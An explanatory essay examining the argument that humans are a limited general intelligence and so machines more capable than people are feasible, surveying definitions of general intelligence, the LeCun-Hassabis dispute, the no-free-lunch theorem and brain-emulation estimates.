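# Are humans a "weak AGI"? What human intelligence shows about the feasibility of more capable systems

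## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn or perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem, planning a journey and picking up a new job. The term distinguishes such a machine from narrow systems like AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go. Definitions differ on how wide a range of tasks the machine must handle and how well, but most compare it with people. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and helped popularize the term, recalls in the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025) that he wanted a name for machines with the kind of generality that people have.

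If people are the yardstick for general intelligence, they are also an example of it, and many who expect machines to surpass humans start from there. Human beings already have general intelligence in a limited form, they reason, so general intelligence is possible, and nobody has found anything that would stop engineers from building a stronger form. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Humans are general intelligences of limited power. They can learn a very wide range of tasks, though slowly, with errors and only up to some level.
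2. Humans are physical systems, and their thinking is something that their brains do.
3. What one physical system does, another system that people build could do.
4. Nothing fixes the human level as the maximum.

Therefore, systems more capable than humans are feasible. "More capable" here means better than people across most cognitive tasks, so a chess engine does not qualify.

The slogan "humans are a weak AGI" is shorthand for premise 1. It has no canonical author and is imprecise, since the A stands for "artificial" and human brains are not artificial.

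Different evidence is relevant to each step. Premise 1 depends on whether people count as generally intelligent, which is partly a matter of definition. Premises 2 and 3 depend on what the existence of human intelligence shows about machines. Premise 4 depends on whether theory or biology limits intelligence to the human level, and on whether current systems already score above people in tests. The conclusion adds the word "feasible", so it also depends on the minimum energy that physics requires for a computation, how much energy data centres use in practice, and whether anyone can supply that much. None of the premises includes a date, so surveys and forecasts of dates are evidence on a separate question.

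### The argument in use

The closest published match is AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a ten-step argument from a research group that studies the future of AI. It starts from the claim that human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible. It adds that there is no known reason to think brains are near the limit, and that machines have some built-in advantages, such as faster signals and no skull to limit their size. From there it argues that superhuman AI is physically possible, that creating it is feasible, and that someone will very likely create it because it would be economically valuable.

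The page's version of premise 1 is more careful than the slogan. No single brain proves that "human level", as AI Impacts defines it, is possible, because no one person can do every job as well as the best person at it. The example has to be the whole human population, with the cost of a task counted as the labour of the one person who does it. For premise 4, the page gives examples rather than a measurement. People already play perfect tic-tac-toe, and no machine could choose lunch from a menu much better than a person does, but there was plenty of room to play Go better than the best humans did. Even where people are near the limit of quality, a machine could do the same job faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts concedes that it has not seen a careful accounting of how many tasks leave room for such improvements.

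Other versions are much shorter. The physicist Max Tegmark told *The Guardian*, as quoted by MIT News, that intelligence is information processing done by moving elementary particles and that "there's no law of physics" against machines more intelligent than people. His remark covers premises 2 and 4. It addresses what physics permits, but not how hard or expensive such a machine would be to build.

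Legg supports premise 4 by comparing the brain's hardware with a data centre's. The brain weighs a few pounds and uses about 20 watts, its channels carry signals at 100 or 200 hertz, and those signals travel at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can weigh several million pounds and draw 200 megawatts, with channels at 10 billion hertz and signals at the speed of light. The data centre therefore has an advantage of six to eight orders of magnitude on all four measures, and Legg concludes that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. The ratios are roughly right, but they compare only resources. The conclusion about intelligence also assumes that ability keeps increasing with resources, and Legg allows that some tasks might be so computationally difficult that even a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people.

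Forum discussions often reduce the same comparison to the brain's small size and low power use. These are good evidence that human intelligence can run on little matter and energy, but poor evidence that superhuman AI would be easy to build. The brain weighs three pounds and uses only part of the body's roughly 100 watts. People argue that engineers, who can use far more of both matter and energy, should therefore find superhuman AI easy to reach, especially since natural selection never bred people for calculus or programming. But a light, efficient device can still be very hard to design.

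A sceptic can also use Premise 1 to argue that AGI would change little. In 2019 a forum writer claimed that AGI already existed in the form of the world's roughly 7.7 billion people, most of whom could be hired for under two dollars an hour. Since few people think that ten times as many humans would transform the world, the writer doubted that artificial general intelligences would do much either. Readers replied that being artificial matters. The birth canal limits the size of human brains but not of machines, and machines might be faster or cheaper than people, or better at working together. Counting humans as general intelligences does not settle this dispute, which is about the value of additional intelligence.

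A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* makes a bolder version of the claim, calling humans, with all their biological limitations, "pretty good evidence that significantly smarter things are practical, not just possible". Someone replied that nobody knows. Evolution has brought human IQ to a range of about 50 to 200, and intelligence might go a thousand times higher or level off at 210. IQ scores rank people against one another, so neither figure has a clear meaning, but the doubt doesn't depend on measuring intelligence by IQ. Others answered that evolution worked with a narrow range of materials, got stuck with poor designs such as the backward-wired retina, and selected for more urgent needs than intelligence, so it would be a strange coincidence if it had stopped near the maximum.

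This exchange shows that premise 4 can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that nobody has found a limit to intelligence at the human level, which is true but proves little. The strong reading, which the conclusion depends on, is that systems could be considerably more intelligent than people. That requires positive evidence, such as the constraints on evolution or Legg's hardware ratios.

Another argument for the claim compares humans with animals. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* sets out the common version, that humans build computers and spacecraft while animals cannot, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide. The post then describes a scenario, labelled as free speculation, in which AI does not end up far above people. The comparison with animals shows a wide range of intelligence, but only below the human level.

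Some critics reject more than one step of the argument. Kevin Kelly (2017), writing in *WIRED*, lists five assumptions behind the expectation of an AI takeover and holds that no evidence supports any of them. One, that people can make human intelligence in silicon, is close to premise 3. Another, that intelligence can expand without limit, is much stronger than the argument needs, because intelligence could have a limit well above the human level.

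More recently, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject premise 1 but keep the conclusion. They deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way, arguing that people are good at what mattered for their survival and feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Yet they still want the field to aim for systems that learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that fill in skills humans lack. The case for machines beyond the human level therefore does not depend on whether human intelligence is "general". Even without premise 1, the human example shows that one kind of physical system can learn a wide, if bounded, set of useful tasks. A machine that beat people across most of that set would be more capable than humans in the sense used here.

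### Four meanings of "weak"

In this argument, a weak AGI is a general intelligence with limited breadth or power, at or near the human level. Some AI safety writers use the phrase the same way for machines at or below the human level. Legg also grades AGI by capability. His "minimal AGI" can at least do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, so a typical person meets that standard by definition. His "full AGI" covers everything human cognition has achieved, including new physics and great symphonies, so no individual meets it. Artificial superintelligence lies beyond that, though he says every definition of it he has tried has had a significant problem.

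A 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses "weak AGI" differently, to mean a system that reasons at the human level but might lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning while in use. It defines a strong AGI as one that can do everything the average person can do on a computer. Under these definitions, an ordinary adult is a strong general intelligence, so the claim that humans are a weak AGI is false.

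Forecasters use the word for a threshold. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site, required one unified system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd puzzles, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to;
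- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" meant that the same system had to be able to, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so four separate programs packaged together would not qualify. The question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person and the bar as fairly low. Metaculus later retitled it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Companion questions cover how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. A forecast about "weakly general AI" is therefore a forecast about when a system will pass these four tests, and that system could still be unable to hold a job.

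The philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" in a different debate, for the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. He contrasted it with "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. This debate is about whether computers can have minds, so a machine could outdo everyone at every task without settling it. Other writers use "weak AI" for narrow systems like AlphaGo.

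### Three kinds of feasibility, and the date

The conclusion that more capable systems are "feasible" can mean three things. A system is physically feasible if the laws of physics allow it. It is technically feasible if people could find out how to build it, and economically feasible if they could build and run it at a price someone would pay. Economic feasibility implies technical feasibility, which implies physical feasibility, but the reverse does not hold.

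AI Impacts uses Niagara Falls to illustrate the gap between what is physically possible and what people can bring about. The exact arrangement of water in the falls over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it has just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. Such a task could be intractable because it is too hard to work out a usable description of the target, or because it is too hard to carry the description out, as when tiny errors grow until the water no longer follows the intended pattern. AI Impacts thinks that neither problem appears to apply to intelligence, but it gives little argument for this. A better reason to discount the analogy is that the waterfall has to match one exact pattern, whereas a machine that outperforms people need not copy any particular brain, and many different designs might work.

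AI Impacts rightly sets aside human reproduction as proof of the technical point. Parents can produce human brains without understanding how they work, so reproduction does not show that people can design a different system with the same abilities.

A technology can work without being economical. Supersonic passenger flight worked, but airlines still retired Concorde. AI Impacts raises the possibility that each human brain has room for the knowledge of only one career. If so, a machine able to do any career would have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost more than the worker it replaced. On the same page, AI Impacts estimates the value of superhuman AI as at least on the scale of the global labour market. This suggests that buyers would pay a great deal, but it doesn't show what the machines would cost to supply. A large total value also doesn't guarantee an incentive to build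 them, since social or legal consequences could cancel that incentive. AI Impacts calls the step from value to incentive relatively uncertain.

Tegmark's remark is only about physical feasibility. The commenter who wrote "practical, not just possible" used the same human example to claim technical feasibility, and perhaps economic feasibility too.

Predicting when a system will arrive is different from claiming that it is feasible in any of these three senses. A feasible system is one that could exist at some time, whether next year or in two centuries. Legg is firm that human intelligence is not the upper limit, but in December 2025 he put even minimal AGI anywhere from one to five years away, with a guess of about two. Economic feasibility depends most on time, because prices fall and a machine that nobody can afford in one decade may be cheap in the next.

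The two main objections bear on different parts of this scheme. The first starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* combines this limit with the assumption that intelligence grows more slowly than computation, so that each further gain in intelligence could require more power than anyone would pay for. This objection threatens economic feasibility most directly, since the brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little power.

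The other objection is about timing. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and a critic can fairly ask why it is useful to know that AGI is possible if nobody can say when it will arrive. In its original question, Metaculus described a "stunning diversity of opinion" on the date, but such disagreement is evidence against feasibility only to the extent that forecasters expect AGI never to arrive.

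## Whether people count as generally intelligent

Premise 1 is that humans are general intelligences of limited power. Whether that is true depends on the definition of general intelligence. Most published definitions use human ability as the standard, so an ordinary adult meets them almost automatically, but a few set a standard without reference to people, and ordinary adults don't meet it.

### Standards that do not refer to people

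Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work equally well for humans, dogs, flies and computer programs. They took the common elements of experts' definitions and condensed them into one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

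- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that gives out rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
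- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

A specialized system scores badly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would outscore Deep Blue by recording which actions earned rewards after which observations, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$.

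Legg and Hutter don't know where a person would rank on this scale. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is set up to process signals from the sense organs, and most environments in $E$ contain nothing like faces, objects or speech. A human might therefore not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. It is hard to build a practical test of this because the measure is only computable in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The scale also has no threshold for counting as generally intelligent. People and flies both have some amount of universal intelligence, and both score below the maximum.

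The scores also depend on the universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language, used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter admit that a different choice can change how agents rank, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, considers the problem much more serious, citing a result that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

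Others object to the weights, which rest on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter consider following this rule part of intelligent behaviour. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

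*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) sets a very demanding standard, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans therefore fail if some other agent can learn even one task that no human can. Yampolskiy finds candidates for such tasks among those that narrow AI systems of the time could perform, such as predicting a person's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina, or extracting a password from the sound of typing. To show that humans cannot learn a task, he suggests estimating how fast people learn it. If a person would need more than 120 years and a computer needs seconds, the task counts as unlearnable for humans.

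Probably no machine could meet this standard either. An agent with more memory can always memorize a longer list, so no finite agent can learn everything that every other agent can. Yampolskiy describes AGI as a superset of all possible narrow AIs and treats it as identical to superintelligence. But he also allows for "limited domain generality", which humans and other animals have within some subset of domains. This is close to the "limited power" in premise 1, so the slogan and the title *Human ≠ AGI* conflict less than they seem to.

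### Standards that take people as the measure

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that measuring intelligence requires a human frame of reference. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. The measure has to account for the knowledge the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. These corrections are needed because a program given unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can reach any level at chess and still be unable to learn anything else. By contrast, a person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that could have gone into many other skills, because nobody is born knowing chess.

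Chollet compares human intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming or sit-ups, so a researcher could extract a general fitness factor from their results, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies evolved for the savanna but can climb Everest or skydive, and human minds can likewise handle linear algebra and the piano. Both are far more flexible than their origins would suggest, yet useless in most conceivable environments. People are bad at planning more than a few years ahead and at multiplying ten-digit numbers, and they effectively cannot navigate in four dimensions.

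The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of points, shows how uneven human ability can be. People find nearly optimal routes very quickly when there are few points on a flat map, apparently by using their visual sense of space. But when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that builds the route by picking the farthest point.

Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to a scope of tasks. People are general over the tasks that humans care about, but specialized relative to any wider range. He allows that a system could learn more efficiently than people or cover a broader scope, and he sees no a priori reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

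Chollet designed ARC to measure this kind of intelligence. It is a set of abstract puzzles that require only basic notions such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, takes the human baseline here to be an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. It also warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzles instead of general intelligence.

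In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use humans as the standard because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their test draws on the test batteries psychologists give people and is organized by the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human mental abilities. It gives an AGI score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

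A well-educated adult passes this test by definition, but a typical person might not. Someone who left school at twelve could fail on knowledge or mathematics they were able to learn, whereas Chollet's definition would correct for the missing schooling. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues more generally that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. An AI can exceed the well-educated adult, but a scale on which 100% means "AGI" is not designed to measure by how much.

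*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists already have a definition of general intelligence, which the debate about AGI has largely ignored. Their "g factor" summarizes the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. However, this doesn't help much with premise 1. The g factor describes differences between people, so one person can have more of it than another even if the whole species is narrow. The tests are also designed by people for people, and they leave out tasks that no human can do.

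In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) address this question most directly. They start from the common definition of a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they call humans "paradigm examples" of general intelligence and contrast them with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but not generally intelligent.

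They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and they think Turing would have made it too. They set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, which they find coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. Their article therefore gives no independent evidence for premise 1. It mainly argues that current language models also count as generally intelligent.

Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes the three tiers of evidence in Chen and colleagues' scheme. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires results such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Most adults reach only the lowest tier, and Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than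 current models provide. A typical person therefore counts as generally intelligent while falling well short of the upper tiers.

Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Kenny Easwaran was not convinced that Turing would have granted the assumption. Turing had a clear idea of universality, but it applied to computation. A universal machine can imitate any other machine, usually much more slowly, and the slowness might make it less intelligent. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then rejects the demand for a body as anthropocentric.

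Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could produce the right answers without intelligence. This challenges the claim about machines but not the claim about people, because he thinks our notion of intelligence starts from what people do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the article, criticizes a slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

Some standards for AGI refer to people but require more than a typical person can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard no individual meets. Bennett requires an AGI to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist, and most people are not scientists.

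Most people would also fail the Metaculus criteria for "weakly general AI", even though the question describes the bar as fairly low. A fluent English speaker should have little trouble with the conversation or the pronoun puzzles. A hundred hours is probably enough for an experienced player to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, if not for everyone. But the system must also reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, which about three quarters of test-takers fail to do by definition. Most test-takers are teenagers who have recently studied the material, so the average adult would probably do worse.

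| Definition | Does a typical person qualify? | Does it leave room above people? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: performance across all computable environments | No pass mark; below the maximum, by an unknown amount | Yes, up to AIXI, which no computer can run |
| Yampolskiy: can learn anything another agent can learn | No | Yes, by definition |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring new skills | Yes, over the range of human tasks | Yes, in efficiency and in scope |
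| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Not necessarily | Yes, though the score is built to detect the human level |
| Chen and colleagues: does almost all human cognitive tasks | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
| Metaculus: passes four tests | Usually not, because of the SAT percentile | Yes |

### LeCun and Hassabis

The question became a public quarrel in December 2025, after Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. People think of themselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion". For example, he said, humans are bad at chess compared with machines because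 they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves.

LeCun had made a similar case years earlier with a thought experiment about the eye, in an interview that Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts them and inserts a device that shuffles their signals in a fixed random order. All the information still arrives, but the brain's connections are local and rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. LeCun is certain that the patient would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation were done in infancy. Nobody has done the experiment, but the reasoning is plausible. A learning system that made no assumptions about which inputs were neighbours would do equally well with or without the shuffle, so the task would be hard for people because of how their brains are organized.

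Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are extremely general, though any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. He argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he regards both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that humans could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

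LeCun's chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well people play, not how many things they can learn. Legg and Hutter had used chess to make the opposite point. They argued that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The shuffled optic nerve is a better example because it involves something people apparently cannot learn well at all.

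In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues replied to Hassabis. They accept his distinction between universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, which he seems to define as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They claim that humans have neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, but say it would not matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and their brains can represent only an infinitesimal share of all possible functions.

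The arithmetic supports the last claim. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of *n* yes-or-no inputs needs a table with 2^*n* entries, and most such functions have no shorter description. A memory of 10^15 bits could hold any function of 49 inputs, but not every function of 50. Machines are limited in the same way, and 100,000 times as much memory raises the limit only from 49 inputs to 66. The argument shows that people are not universal, but because it applies to every finite system, it is little help in comparing people with machines.

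Hassabis's standard, by contrast, excludes too little. People meet it in a sense, because a person with enough paper and time can carry out any program by hand. But a laptop with enough storage can also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The hard part is finding the right program for a new task in a reasonable time and from a reasonable amount of data, and a standard that required this would be close to Chollet's definition.

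Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, but they leave "important" undefined. No person could qualify, since nobody can learn to beat the best humans at everything. They call Chollet's definition the most similar to their own, but they reject his use of human benchmarks and the word "general". He concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. They dismiss the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent for much the same reason, and Legg and Hutter's as infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments.

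### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In Chollet's summary, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, and he counts human intelligence as one of these algorithms. If that were true of the problems people actually face, no machine could be more capable than a human overall.

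A small example shows why it is not. Three points, A, B and C, each have the label 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions, one for each way to label the points. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict C's. One rule is to copy B's label, and another is to predict the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copy B | Opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
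| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Every rule is right for exactly four of the eight functions. For each pair of labels for A and B, two functions fit, one with C = 0 and one with C = 1. A rule has to pick one label for C, so it is right for one of these functions and wrong for the other. There are four possible pairs, so the rule is right for four functions in total.

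Suppose that only the constant functions occur, the ones that give all three points the same label. Copying is then always right and predicting the opposite always wrong. Copying still does better if other functions sometimes occur. If constant functions make up 90% of cases and the other six share the remaining 10% equally, copying is right about 93% of the time, because it also succeeds on two of those six.

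The tie between the rules thus depends on treating all eight functions as equally likely. If they were, the labels of A and B would carry no information about C, and neither a brain nor a machine could learn anything. But Chollet notes that the laws of physics make the universe a specialized environment, so its problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Yampolskiy cites Tegmark and others, who argue that physics favours exceptionally simple probability distributions and that this partly explains why deep learning succeeds. Legg and Hutter reply similarly to critics who say that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Their formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones, so the theorem doesn't apply.

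The theorem therefore sets no limit on how well a system can perform in our world. If it ruled out machines more capable than people, it would also rule out people who perform better than random guessing. Counting the functions a brain cannot represent has a similar weakness, because it treats every function as equally important. Nearly all of those functions map inputs to outputs with no pattern, and nobody would ever need to learn them.

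The theorem does imply that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. Hassabis concedes this when he says that a finite system must specialize to some degree. Chollet goes further and says that people's ability to generalize comes from the assumptions they are born with.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that specialists will beat generalists. Their separate argument about resources is that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument works best if the tasks have nothing in common. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete for capacity. The argument is a reason to doubt that one system will be the best at everything, but not that one system could beat people at most things.

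Choosing among many algorithms would not exempt an AI from the theorem, although Yampolskiy claims it would. In the example, a program that looks at A and B and then chooses between copying and predicting the opposite is just another rule, and it too is right for four functions out of eight. But the theorem doesn't limit performance in our world, so an AI doesn't need to be exempt from it.

### A disagreement about the word "general"

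Neither side denies that people can learn medicine, plumbing and chess, or that there are tasks they cannot learn. Hassabis says that finite systems must specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans can do or quickly learn a wide range of incredible things. The two sides disagree about whether ability this broad but limited should be called "general".

Majumdar argues that the word has no definite meaning until we specify the tasks, how likely each one is, how performance is scored and what resources the system may use. Premise 1 can be restated in these terms as the claim that, over the range of mental work people do, an ordinary person can learn a wide variety of tasks to a useful level within a human lifetime and with a human amount of practice. Nobody in the dispute rejects this version, and it is strong enough for the rest of the argument.

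Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the choice of word matters because researchers who mistake human abilities for generality will set their goals too low. This is a fair point about research goals, and it also supports the conclusion that machines could surpass people. If human intelligence is a narrow adaptation to the problems of survival, there are more tasks that people do poorly and a machine could do much better. Someone who denies premise 1 for this reason should find premise 4 easier to accept.

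No definition can settle what people are able to build. Yampolskiy defines AGI as equal to superintelligence, then concludes "from definitions" that the transition from one to the other would be fast. But engineers who had built a machine as capable as a person would still have to work out how to improve it, and that could take a week or a century whatever they called the machine. Similarly, denying that humans are generally intelligent doesn't make the things people can learn any harder for a machine to learn.

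## What the existence of human intelligence shows about machines

Premise 2 is that human thinking is something brains do, which most of neuroscience supports. If this is true, an arrangement of ordinary matter running on about 20 watts can think as people do. No law of physics forbids such an arrangement, because billions of human brains exist.

Premise 3, that people could build another system to do the same, goes beyond what the example shows. Brains are made of living cells, so they don't show that silicon would also work, or that software on a digital computer could be enough. Nor do they show that engineers could find a design, or what an artificial version would cost to run. Strictly, the example doesn't even guarantee that a brain grown in a vat would work, since there may be only one way for a working brain to form.

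The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he argued that animal intelligence should give engineers the same confidence about intelligent machines (reported in Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012). But birds didn't show that people could build a light enough engine, and the aeroplanes that eventually flew didn't flap their wings. Premise 3 likewise needs support beyond the example of human intelligence.

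### Emulating a brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers two arguments that would supply some of that support. He is a philosopher of mind, and by "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
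3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless something, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, stops people from using their capacity to build it. By emulating a brain, he means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to replicate "approximate patterns of behavior".

Philosophers have disputed each premise. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which concerns truths that a formal system cannot prove, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. Chalmers replies that both Penrose and Dreyfus allow that the brain could be some other kind of mechanism. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and in that case engineers could try to build devices that use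 the same processes. This reply preserves the conclusion, but the resulting machine might not be a digital computer.

John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The objection he finds hardest to dismiss is that something non-physical affects what the brain does, in a way that nobody could emulate or create. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the question settled.

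Premise 2 of the emulation argument is the one that matters for engineering. Chalmers supports it by saying that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This claim concerns physical feasibility, and Topper (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?* why it might not help in practice. The brain has more than a hundred billion cells with trillions of atoms each, and no realistic computer could follow every atom. AI researchers therefore look for a simpler description of intelligence, but the brain's existence doesn't guarantee that there is one.

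Topper took the idea from Dreyfus. Planets follow differential equations without solving them, and a soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface without minimizing an integral. If the brain produces intelligence in the same way, without computing anything, then we can't infer from its modest size and power how much computing a machine would need. Topper says at the end of his article that he no longer thinks the argument holds. Part of it seems right, since a process that happens easily in nature can take a lot of computing to simulate. But computers predict the paths of planets and the shapes of soap films very well without tracking a single molecule, because a coarser description is enough. Whether the same is true of a brain is an empirical question.

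The computing needed to simulate a human brain depends heavily on how detailed the neuron models must be. Shulman and Bostrom put a very simple model of a neuron at about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a standard measure of computer speed. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which realistically reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, needs 1.2 million, and models that divide the neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. For a human brain of just under 10^11 neurons, the totals are roughly 10^14, 10^17 and 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. The fastest supercomputers reach around 10^18, which is enough for the first two kinds of model but not for the most detailed.

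The need for data about a real brain is another obstacle to emulation, besides computing power. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The project had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

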